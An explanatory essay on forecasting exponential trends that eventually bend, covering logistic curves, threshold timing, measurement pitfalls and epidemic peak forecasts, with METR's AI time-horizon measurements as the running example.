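# Forecasting an exponential trend that must eventually bend

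## Exponential growth and what it means for it to bend

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor per unit of time. Money at compound interest, bacteria with plenty of food, and the case count early in an epidemic all grow this way, because what each adds in a given period is proportional to what is already there. A quantity y that grows exponentially obeys y' = ky, where y' is the speed at which y grows and k is its growth rate. The solution is y(t) = y₀e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting level. The doubling time is ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k, however large the quantity becomes. Ten doublings multiply the starting level by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by slightly more than a million.

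On an ordinary chart, an exponential trend looks flat for a long while and then almost vertical, and the point where it seems to take off depends only on how far the chart extends. Forecasters therefore prefer a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Since ln y = ln y₀ + kt, an exponential trend on this axis is a straight line with slope k. A bend is a lasting change in the growth rate, which appears as a change in the line's slope. Growth can bend upward or downward, but here "bend" alone means a downward bend.

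### The logistic curve

Thomas Malthus built his 1798 essay on population around the exponential model. Forty years later the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst added a limit to it:

y' = k(1 − y/L)y

Here L is the ceiling, the level at which growth stops, and k is what the growth rate would be with no ceiling. The bracket is the fraction of L still left to grow into, and it lowers the growth rate as y rises. At 1% of the ceiling the growth rate is still 0.99k, too close to k to distinguish from it in most real data sets. It is 0.9k at 10% of the ceiling, 0.5k at 50%, and 0.1k at 90%. This produces the logistic curve, the standard S-shape, which is exponential at first and then flattens towards L.

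The inflection point is where absolute growth is fastest. On a logistic curve it falls at L/2, by which time the proportional growth rate has already halved. Yearly additions keep rising until the inflection point, but the slope on a logarithmic axis falls well before it. Many real growth curves are asymmetrical, unlike the logistic, so the logistic is more useful for reasoning about growth than for forecasting a curve's exact shape.

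### Four events that go by one name

People who predict "the end of the exponential" may mean any of four things, which have very different consequences. If a quantity doubles every year and stands at 100 when the bend comes, it would have reached 102,400 ten years later without the bend.

Growth may slow but remain exponential. If the doubling time lengthens from one year to two, the line on the logarithmic axis continues at half its former slope, and the quantity reaches 3,200 after ten years.

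Growth may become linear, with the same amount added each year. A quantity that stands at 100 when the trend bends, and keeps adding about 69 a year, its pace at that moment, reaches about 790 after ten years. This looks like steady progress on an ordinary chart, but on a logarithmic axis the line keeps flattening, because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

Most people picture the bend as a plateau. A logistic curve with its inflection point at 100 has a ceiling of 200 and is very close to it after ten years. The usual example is the total number of cases in an epidemic. Infections multiply until most people have caught the disease and the pathogen runs out of people to infect. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also uses this example (a sigmoid is any S-shaped curve).

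The last case is a pause followed by new growth. If the quantity stays flat for three years and then doubles yearly again, it reaches 12,800. Technologies often advance this way, through stacked S-curves, in which successive technologies each flatten but their combined progress can look like one long trend. The essay's example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets and their successors, as each neared its limit and a better one replaced it. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, which the essay attributes partly to economics, since nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. So an observer in the middle of a pause can't easily tell it from a plateau.

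### Why the bend is certain and its date is not

Anything that grows exponentially and consumes a finite resource must eventually stop growing exponentially. A process that uses one millionth of a resource's yearly supply, and doubles its use every year, needs the whole supply after twenty years. Substitutes or more efficient use may let the growth continue for longer, but those have limits too, and a few more decades of doubling exhaust them.

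This argument holds for any finite supply, large or small, and is as valid in the first year of a trend as in the last, so it can't be used to date the bend. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential ends, but objects that people often assume the end will come at about the time they happen to be analysing the trend. Forecasters who can date a bend do so from knowledge of the mechanism. Epidemiologists, for example, can do it when they know how fast a disease spreads, how quickly patients recover and how many people are susceptible. Early data alone seldom help, because the start of a logistic curve is compatible with very different ceilings.

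Growth that depends on a finite supply can also speed up before it slows. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity, so that y' = ky². Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. No physical quantity can reach infinity, but one can follow the formula for some time before a limit slows it. During that time, a forecaster who expects only a slowdown will predict too little growth.

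### The running example: METR's time horizon

The growth of AI capabilities is a current case in which almost everything above is in dispute. The best-known measure of this growth comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with 50% success. Task length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

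Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as choosing the shell script from a list of four file names. Converting data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples takes about an hour, speeding up a piece of trading software with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours. Skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience supplied the timings, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The researchers then tested 13 AI models released from 2019 onward on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and found the length at which the curve crosses 50%. (This curve is also logistic, but it relates success to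 task length and doesn't describe growth over time.) For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, that length was about 50 minutes.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, and the model itself usually finishes several times faster. The model's chance of success on two-hour tasks is about even on average, but it varies by task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at roughly a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the work, such as freshly hired contractors, so an eight-hour horizon represents much less than a day's work by an experienced employee who knows the project. At a stricter standard of 80%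 success, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were about five times shorter but grew at a similar pace.

The horizons lay close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis against release dates. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024. If the trend continued, models would reach tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Going from 50 minutes to 167 hours takes 7.6 doublings, which would take nearly four and a half years at seven months each and about two and a quarter years at 3.6 months each.

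Taken at face value, the two figures show an upward bend, but this reading needs some caution because the tasks changed too. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and METR (2026) had already warned in January that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included. Critics have also questioned the scale itself, but in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), every variation tested changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

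Other evidence points to acceleration too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that progress on several of the four capability measures it examined clearly sped up around 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. One of the four was its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Its analysts added that the speed-up may be confined to tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. Progress may accelerate further because AI now helps to build AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR recently estimated that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

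The argument about finite resources still applies to AI indirectly. A time horizon is a measurement and consumes nothing, but the chips, electricity, money and research effort needed for each new model can run short. Nobody can calculate a maximum horizon in hours the way an epidemiologist can count the people a disease could infect, and a model that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have no finite horizon.

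### How little time a distant ceiling buys

It is tempting to think that if the ceiling is very far up, the bend must be far off in time. On a logistic curve that starts from y₀, the inflection point arrives after

t = ln(L/y₀ − 1)/k

When the ceiling is many times the present level, the "− 1" has little effect and the wait is close to log₂(L/y₀) doublings. Multiplying the ceiling by ten adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings to the wait, whatever the ceiling was before. That is about one year at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or a little under two years at the original seven months.

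| Ceiling higher by a factor of | Extra doublings before the inflection point | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.0 years | 5.8 years |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 6.0 years | 11.6 years |

Even a thousandfold larger supply postpones the bend by only a few years, which should temper optimism about resources. Confidence that a limit is near is also risky, because someone who finds a real limit but puts it ten times too low will see the trend continue for another year or two, which may be long enough for something they had ruled out to happen. The growth rate affects the date far more than the ceiling does. A ceiling a million times above the present level, at 3.6 months per doubling, gives almost the same inflection date as a ceiling a thousand times above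 it at seven months. This assumes that k stays constant until the ceiling begins to slow growth. If the trend slows for some other reason, it will bend sooner.

### Whether the threshold comes first

Most decisions depend less on the bend itself than on whether the quantity crosses a given threshold before the trend bends. A grid operator wants to know whether demand will exceed capacity, a hospital whether patients will outnumber beds, and an AI developer or regulator whether models will be able to do some particular dangerous or valuable thing.

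A logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling crosses a threshold later than a pure exponential would, and the delay depends mostly on how close the threshold is to the ceiling. The delay is only about 0.15 doubling times for a threshold at 10% of the ceiling, one doubling time at 50%, and 3.3 at 90%. The curve never crosses a threshold above the ceiling. Knowing that growth will eventually flatten is therefore a reason to expect the trend to stay below a threshold only if there is also reason to think the ceiling is near or below that threshold.

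The forecaster doesn't know the present growth rate, when the bend will come, or how the quantity will grow afterward. Suppose the threshold is ten times the present level and the bend comes in exactly one year. If the quantity doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches the threshold just as the bend arrives. If it doubles every seven months, it has grown only 3.3-fold by then, and whether and when it reaches the threshold depends on growth after the bend. The crossing comes about 22 months after the bend if the doubling time lengthens to fourteen months, and about 21 months after if growth becomes linear at the pace it had reached. With a two-year pause before growth resumes at the old rate, the crossing comes 35 months after the bend. If the bend is the inflection point of a logistic curve, the quantity levels off at about 6.6 times its present level and never reaches the threshold.

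## Choosing what to measure

The arithmetic about thresholds relies on the measure tracking the quantity a decision depends on. Sometimes it doesn't, and the measure can bend even though the quantity hasn't. In an epidemic, confirmed cases stop growing once laboratories reach their daily testing limit, even if infections are still doubling every few days. When the laboratories expand, confirmed cases can rise faster than infections. A forecaster therefore has to choose the measure, and learn how it can diverge from the quantity of interest, before fitting a curve.

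### Scores with a maximum

Scores on any test marked out of 100% must flatten, however steadily the test-takers improve. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) start at 1 to 19 and grow 19-fold each year. Its score goes from 5% to 50% in the first year, to 95% in the second and to 99.7% in the third. The score rises tenfold, then 1.9-fold, then 1.05-fold, which looks like a severe bend on a logarithmic axis even though the odds grew at the same rate throughout.

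FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, went through this whole range in 14 months. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the strongest models. The top score can now rise by at most 2.4 points, however much the models improve at mathematics.

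Benchmarks saturate quickly partly because of how developers design them. In a January note on the limits of its own method, METR (2026) explained that developers mostly write tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within one or two years. If developers guess well, scores will climb steeply and then plateau, possibly below 100% because some questions are faulty.

Converting scores to odds removes the upper limit, but it makes the top of the range very noisy. On a test of 50 questions, 48 correct answers give odds of 24 to 1 and 49 give odds of 49 to 1, so one more correct answer roughly doubles the odds.

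### What one unit means

METR's time horizon has no maximum, but whether an unbounded quantity grows exponentially depends on the unit used to measure it. A sound whose power doubles every year grows exponentially in watts but linearly in decibels, gaining about three decibels a year, because the decibel is a logarithmic unit.

The same choice is built into time horizons. METR's equation for a model's odds of success on a task can be written as

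odds = (h/t)^β

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h doubles, the odds on every task rise by the same factor, 2^β. Equal steps in ability, counted in log-odds, therefore appear as equal multiplications of the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also computed a plain ability score from METR's data, with no minutes attached. After rescaling, it matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly. The same test results therefore support one chart on which ability rises in a straight line and another on which the horizon grows exponentially.

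The equation explains why progress appears as multiplication, but not why the multiplications come at a regular pace, because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, it doesn't include release dates. This counts against *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), which argues that the straight line on the logarithmic chart follows almost automatically from the equation, since a new model that solves one more task will continue the trend. A reply to shash42 adds that many other curves relating success to task length give the same exponential trend.

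A more serious problem is that the unit may represent different amounts of ability at different points on the scale. The horizon's growth rate is the rate at which ability improves, multiplied by how much the horizon grows for each step in ability. If that second factor is constant, a bend in the horizon reflects a bend in ability, but if it varies, the horizon can bend even while ability improves steadily.

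Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty added by each doubling of human time varies with the length of the task. They used results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared this with how long it took people. METR's equation assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They instead allowed the relation to take any rising shape, and it came out close to METR's assumption over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where human time is a poor guide to difficulty for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both steps are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results better than METR's on tasks left out of the fitting, especially for systems with horizons of two to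 15 minutes.

If ability rises steadily, a horizon corrected for this will rise quickly through the flat stretch and more slowly beyond it. The chart then bends upward and later downward, even though the pace of AI progress hasn't changed. METR's own chart doesn't show these bends because its equation assumes a constant conversion. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth that METR observed, and the flat stretch is short compared with the whole range. But they see no reason why tasks longer than the present maximum of about 30 hours should follow the same relation. Another flat stretch above that length would make horizons jump, and a steep one would make them stall. A forecaster could easily mistake that stall for the end of the trend.

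Changing the definition of success can alter the trend even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people who attempted them. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so the success rate a model must beat falls. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The comparison with people is more useful for deciding whether to give work to a person or a model, while a fixed success rate, such as 50%, is more useful to someone who needs the work done at a given reliability.

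### Changing the tasks or the stopwatch

A measure can also shift because its makers change the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It then retested 14 models. The doubling times changed as follows.

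| Models included in the trend | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The recent trend steepened because the revision lowered the horizons of weaker models and raised those of stronger ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The trend since 2019 held steady partly because METR didn't retest any model from before 2023 and reused the old results for the earliest ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the revised horizon measures something slightly different from the original.

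The revision put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at five hours and 20 minutes. A horizon of one working month is about five doublings beyond that, which would take 27 months if each doubling takes 165 days and 21 months if each takes 131. Using the trend since 2024, with the same new tasks, shortens the forecast to about 15 months. The choice of starting year therefore affects this forecast more than the choice of tasks.

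ErnestScribbler's November 2026 robustness check altered the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known, to allow for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that no person had completed. The doubling times moved by less than 10%, but this does not contradict the previous point, because the check tested something else. The horizons were much less stable than the doubling time. Taking failed attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

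If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every horizon should be 2.3 times as long, and the line on the logarithmic chart moves up without changing slope. The error equals 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling. Timing a different group of people would have a similar effect. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the idea to a separate machine-learning benchmark, uses a median AI researcher working without AI help as its standard, whereas METR let people use AI on some of its tasks. Its author expects such differences to change the level of the horizons more than the doubling time.

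An error changes the slope of the trend line only if it grows or shrinks with task length. At least two possible errors could do this, in opposite directions. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would make their times too short and mean that the true horizon is growing faster than METR's chart shows. METR (2026) warned in March that its longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. That would make the best models look better than they are. The noise is large. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on guesses for the rest.

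The less growth a trend line covers, the more such an error changes its slope. METR's tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If the long end is wrong by a factor of two compared with the short end, the total growth is off by one doubling in 13, or about 8%. Only six doublings separate GPT-4o, with a horizon of about five minutes, from Claude Opus 4.5, so the same error there would be about 17%. Recent trends, which interest forecasters most, are therefore the easiest to distort. METR acknowledged in its January note that errors in the longest tasks could have led it to misjudge the acceleration in 2025.

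### How precise each point is

METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, but they widen as a model's time horizon nears the length of the longest tasks in the set. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 95% interval of one hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Adding more long tasks narrowed this to about three to 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

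As a test saturates, a percentage score flattens, while a time horizon becomes uncertain. METR can measure a horizon only if the model fails enough of the tasks, so a model that solved every task would have no measurable horizon. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to a February progress report (METR, 2026), and METR now labels measurements above 16 hours on the January set unreliable. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks, but its title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure", which suggests that the problem remains.

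Near the edge of the set, reasonable choices in the analysis also matter. METR's March note gives these estimates for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 hours |
| Corrected for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
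| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, the model's horizon falls even though its record improves. The real model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the fitted curve can only account for those failures by sloping more gently. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. METR regards its noise correction as very uncertain, but all the estimates in the table are within the published interval or right at its edge. The highest is slightly more than double the lowest.

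A single new model somewhat above or below the line therefore means little. Comparisons between models are a little more precise than the separate error bars suggest, because all the models attempt the same tasks and tend to share errors. Even so, METR sees little sense in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### Benchmarks and real work

A precise measure can still be the wrong one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own work. METR has not measured all the models involved, so Naam estimated their benchmark horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The estimated frontier on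 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times the one at Google (roughly nine minutes).

A large gap in level is plausible. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the result as a whole. Its horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the results useful.

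Naam responds to three objections, each affecting a different part of the comparison. One is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. This matters most for the 26.7-hour figure, which is well beyond the range where METR considered its own measurements reliable. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. If so, the ratios of 133 and 177 exaggerate the gap, because they compare two companies' work with the frontier of the whole field. The ratios of 33 and 41 would be unaffected, because they compare like with like.

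The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible, perhaps because the request makes no sense or the agent lacks access to a file. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to the share of such tasks. Suppose a model follows METR's curve, with an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as its 50% horizon. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, the model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which cuts its 80% horizon to a fifth of what it was. If 19% are impossible, the horizon is about 32 times shorter than it was, which could explain nearly the whole gap that Naam found for OpenAI. If 20% are impossible, the model can't reach 80% at any length.

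Impossible tasks can't explain a growing gap between benchmark and real-work horizons, however. As long as their share stays the same, they shorten every model's horizon by the same factor and don't change the doubling time. So whether the gap is constant matters more than its size. A constant 33-fold gap equals five doublings, or 18 months at the latest pace, so someone forecasting real work could keep METR's trend and make every date 18 months later. But if real-work horizons double only every seven months while benchmark horizons double every 3.6, the gap triples each year. A real-work horizon of 12 minutes at 80% success would then take more than five and a half years to reach one month, instead of just under three with a constant gap.

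Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is the most important part of the case but so far the weakest. Four months is barely more than one doubling at METR's latest pace, and errors of a factor of two are common in this field. Staff may also have handed over harder work as the models improved, which would lower measured success. METR found similar exponential trends with very different horizons across other kinds of task, which favours a gap in level. But Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's chart, replied in a comment on Transformer that these benchmarks share the same faults, including guessed human times, unrealistic tasks and companies training their models for the benchmarks. The present evidence supports a large gap in level but does not settle whether the slopes differ. A year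 or two of internal data from several companies, with a fixed mix of tasks, would do much to settle that.

### A checklist for any measure

The same questions apply to a count of solar panels or infections as to a score for AI.

1. Does the measure have a limit? The limit may be in the instrument, like a laboratory's testing capacity or the longest task in a set. It may also be at the bottom, as with pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text, which can't fall below zero. Flattening near a limit is no evidence that the underlying trend has bent.

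2. Does one unit mean the same thing all along the scale? If nobody knows, it helps to plot a second measure with a different unit and different data, and to see whether both bend at the same time. Two measures built from the same tests will share the same distortions.

3. How large is the error on each point, counted in doublings? An error of one doubling either way hides several months of change in a fast trend but a decade or more in a slow one. Errors that all the points share shift the line, and those that grow along the scale tilt it.

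4. Is rising spending buying the gains? A trend plotted only against dates conceals this, so the forecaster should also plot it against money or computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis that put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. One of its projections returned to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of that yet.

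5. Does the measure track what the decision depends on? METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that this takes far more than a good 50% horizon. A defender against cyberattacks has the opposite concern, since an attacker who can cheaply try again a hundred times may need to succeed only once.

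## Why data from before the bend do not show where it lies

Even with a sound measure and a long record of growth, fitting an S-shaped curve tends to give a poor forecast of when the bend will come unless the data already extend past the inflection point. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why. The fitted curve usually passes close to every point, but data from before the bend contain plenty of information about how fast a quantity grows and very little about what will slow it down.

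### Growth and damping

Sandberg and colleagues describe S-shaped growth with the equation

y' = kH(y)y

Here k is the initial growth rate, and the damping term H is the fraction of that rate that remains when the quantity is y. H is close to 1 when y is near zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling L. The logistic curve is the special case H = 1 − y/L.

The ceiling is the level at which H reaches zero, and the inflection point comes at the level where H(y) × y is largest. Before the bend, the quantity has reached neither level, so the data cover only low values of y, where H can be close to 1 regardless of its values at higher y.

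If the curve is exactly logistic and the measurements are perfect, this is no obstacle, because three points are enough to calculate k, L and the date of the inflection point. But a real process need not be logistic. Sandberg and colleagues give a simple alternative:

H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

With this term, there is no damping until y reaches half the ceiling, after which H falls linearly from 1 to 0. Below L/2 the curve is a pure exponential, and L has no effect on it. A quantity with a ceiling of 2 and another with a ceiling of 5 follow the same path until they reach 1, when the first starts to slow. Even with infinitely many error-free measurements from before that point, we could not tell them apart. Statisticians call L unidentifiable here because different values of it would produce exactly the same data.

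Early data can also match in less artificial cases, even when the later outcomes differ. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population with a small group (10% of people) and a large one (90%). In one simulation, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group were immune, and everyone who caught the disease became infectious after a day. In the other, 10% of the small group and nobody in the large group were immune, but people in the large group took ten days to become infectious. The case counts matched for about 18 days and then diverged sharply. An analyst working on day 17 should have made the same forecast for both. Sales of a new technology are hard to forecast for the same reason if the first buyers are enthusiasts who behave differently from everyone else.

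### How faint the slowdown is on a logistic curve

Suppose the forecaster knows that the curve is logistic. Its growth rate falls from the start, but the effect is small for a long time. An exponential that continued at the initial growth rate would exceed the logistic curve by a factor of 1/(1 − y/L), where y is the logistic curve's current value and L is its upper limit.

| Level as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate | Extrapolated exponential, as a multiple of the actual level | Timing at 3.6 months per doubling |
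|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9k | 1.1 | 11 months before the inflection point |
| 20% | 0.8k | 1.25 | 7 months before |
| 33% | 0.67k | 1.5 | 3.6 months before |
| 50% | 0.5k | 2 | at the inflection point |
| 67% | 0.33k | 3 | 3.6 months after |
| 80% | 0.2k | 5 | 7 months after |

At the inflection point, the quantity is only a factor of two below the old exponential, which is about the error on a single time-horizon measurement. So the inflection point may already have arrived even if one new model lands exactly on the trend line.

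Several measurements together constrain the ceiling only a little better than one does. Suppose they establish the present level to within 10%, the forecaster knows k exactly, and the quantity shows no shortfall from the exponential. This excludes ceilings lower than about 11 times the present level. Even with such unusually good evidence, the forecaster can be sure of only 3.3 more doublings before the inflection point, or one year at METR's latest pace.

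k is uncertain too, and a lower k can look like damping. A pure exponential with a growth rate of 0.69k stays within 8% of a logistic curve while the logistic rises from 12% to 50% of its ceiling, or about two doublings. Someone with data from only that stretch would see a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis and conclude that growth was exponential. A longer record would show that growth used to be faster, but only if k had stayed constant, and METR's recent doubling times suggest that for AI it has not.

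Sandberg and colleagues cite work by Aidan Daly and others that measured how sensitive a fitted growth curve is to each parameter. Early data are sensitive to k and almost insensitive to L. After the inflection point this reverses, so the data become good for estimating L and poor for estimating k.

### What a fit returns anyway

Fitting software returns a ceiling and a date for the bend even when the data contain almost no information about them. Sandberg and colleagues tested such estimates by simulation. Their true curve was logistic, with k = 1, a ceiling of 1 and the inflection point at time 0. They took readings at times −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and estimated the ceiling from these five points, using a prior that treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely. Over 500 runs, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when k was unknown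 and 1.04 when k was known.

These are averages over many runs, but a real forecaster gets only one, and Sandberg and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in a single run is far larger. The prior also helped, because its average was 1, the correct ceiling, so a run with no data would have returned the right answer. The data were weak, since the true values at the first three points were smaller than the typical noise. The simulation better supports a more modest conclusion, that knowing the growth rate from another source improves the estimate of the ceiling.

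In another simulation, they refitted a logistic curve to an epidemic as new cases came in. Until the real inflection point arrived, around day 20, its estimated date stayed close to the day of the forecast and moved forward with it. Sandberg and colleagues also found that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the present level. This is the same error, since a logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling.

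If the bend had come well before the last data point, the flattening would be visible, so a fit rules out early dates. A bend far in the future fits about as well as no bend at all. If the last few readings happen to be a little low, they look like the start of a slowdown, and the best fit places the inflection point near the end of the record. If they happen to be a little high, the best-fitting ceiling is enormous or infinite, and the forecaster may discard the result as a failed fit. The remaining definite dates cluster around the present. A year later, the same method gives new dates clustered around the new present. Sandberg and colleagues see this pattern in decades of predictions that oil production was about to peak.

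### Forecasting the peak of an epidemic

Epidemics ought to be relatively easy to forecast, because researchers understand the mechanism and new data arrive every day. *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) examines how well anyone could have forecast the peak of Spain's first wave of COVID-19.

In their model, people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. Each infected person at first infects R₀ others on average, and under lockdown this number falls towards R₀ × p/(p + q). If it falls below 1, infections peak and decline. If it stays above 1, growth slows to a second exponential with a longer doubling time, which lasts until susceptible people begin to run out. The curve bends in both cases, so the bend alone can't show whether the lockdown will bring the epidemic under control.

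Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown. It matched the past data well, but gave a 26% chance that the measures would produce a peak and a 74% chance that they would only slow the spread. The 95% range extended from infections flattening to infections continuing to grow exponentially. The peak came around 18 April.

The 26% figure was not necessarily a bad forecast. On 30 March, the day after the data ended, Spain closed all businesses that did not provide key services, and Castro and colleagues think this may have contributed to the peak. A curve fitted to the earlier data could not have accounted for that decision.

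Better records would not have removed the uncertainty. In the preprint of *Predictability* (2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues generated noise-free artificial data using the middle estimates from the Spanish fit. With those values, the doubling time lengthens from 1.7 days to about a month, but confinement never brings a peak. When they fitted the model to the growing phase alone, the results still allowed widely different futures, including a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control. Someone who knew the data were perfect could settle the matter, but a method meant for real data has to allow for noise. Adding more data did not always narrow the range of possible futures either.

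Other outbreaks support the view that a turning point becomes clear only after it has passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, found that its method could detect three turning points five to ten days after they occurred. The second wave's turning point came on 24 May. A fit to data through 25 May put the wave's total at 223 cases, with an interval of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271, and by 6 June it had settled at 249, just above that first interval.

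*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* likewise reports that in Brazil's Zika outbreaks of 2015 and 2016, estimates of the final size settled down only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. The researchers could improve the estimates with information other than case counts. Mosquitoes carry Zika, and their numbers in Brazil drop to a low level from May each year, so the turning point would probably come before then. The closer the assumed date of the turning point was to the real date, the closer the estimated final size was to the estimate from the full data.

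### A logistic curve for AI

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani applied the same kind of fit to METR's time horizons. METR rejects logistic fits on the grounds that it has seen no slowing in the trend, and that fitting only the left side of the curve can produce "wildly different asymptotes". Ge and colleagues objected that METR had dismissed the S-curve without publishing supporting figures. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 models, each among the best available when it appeared, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

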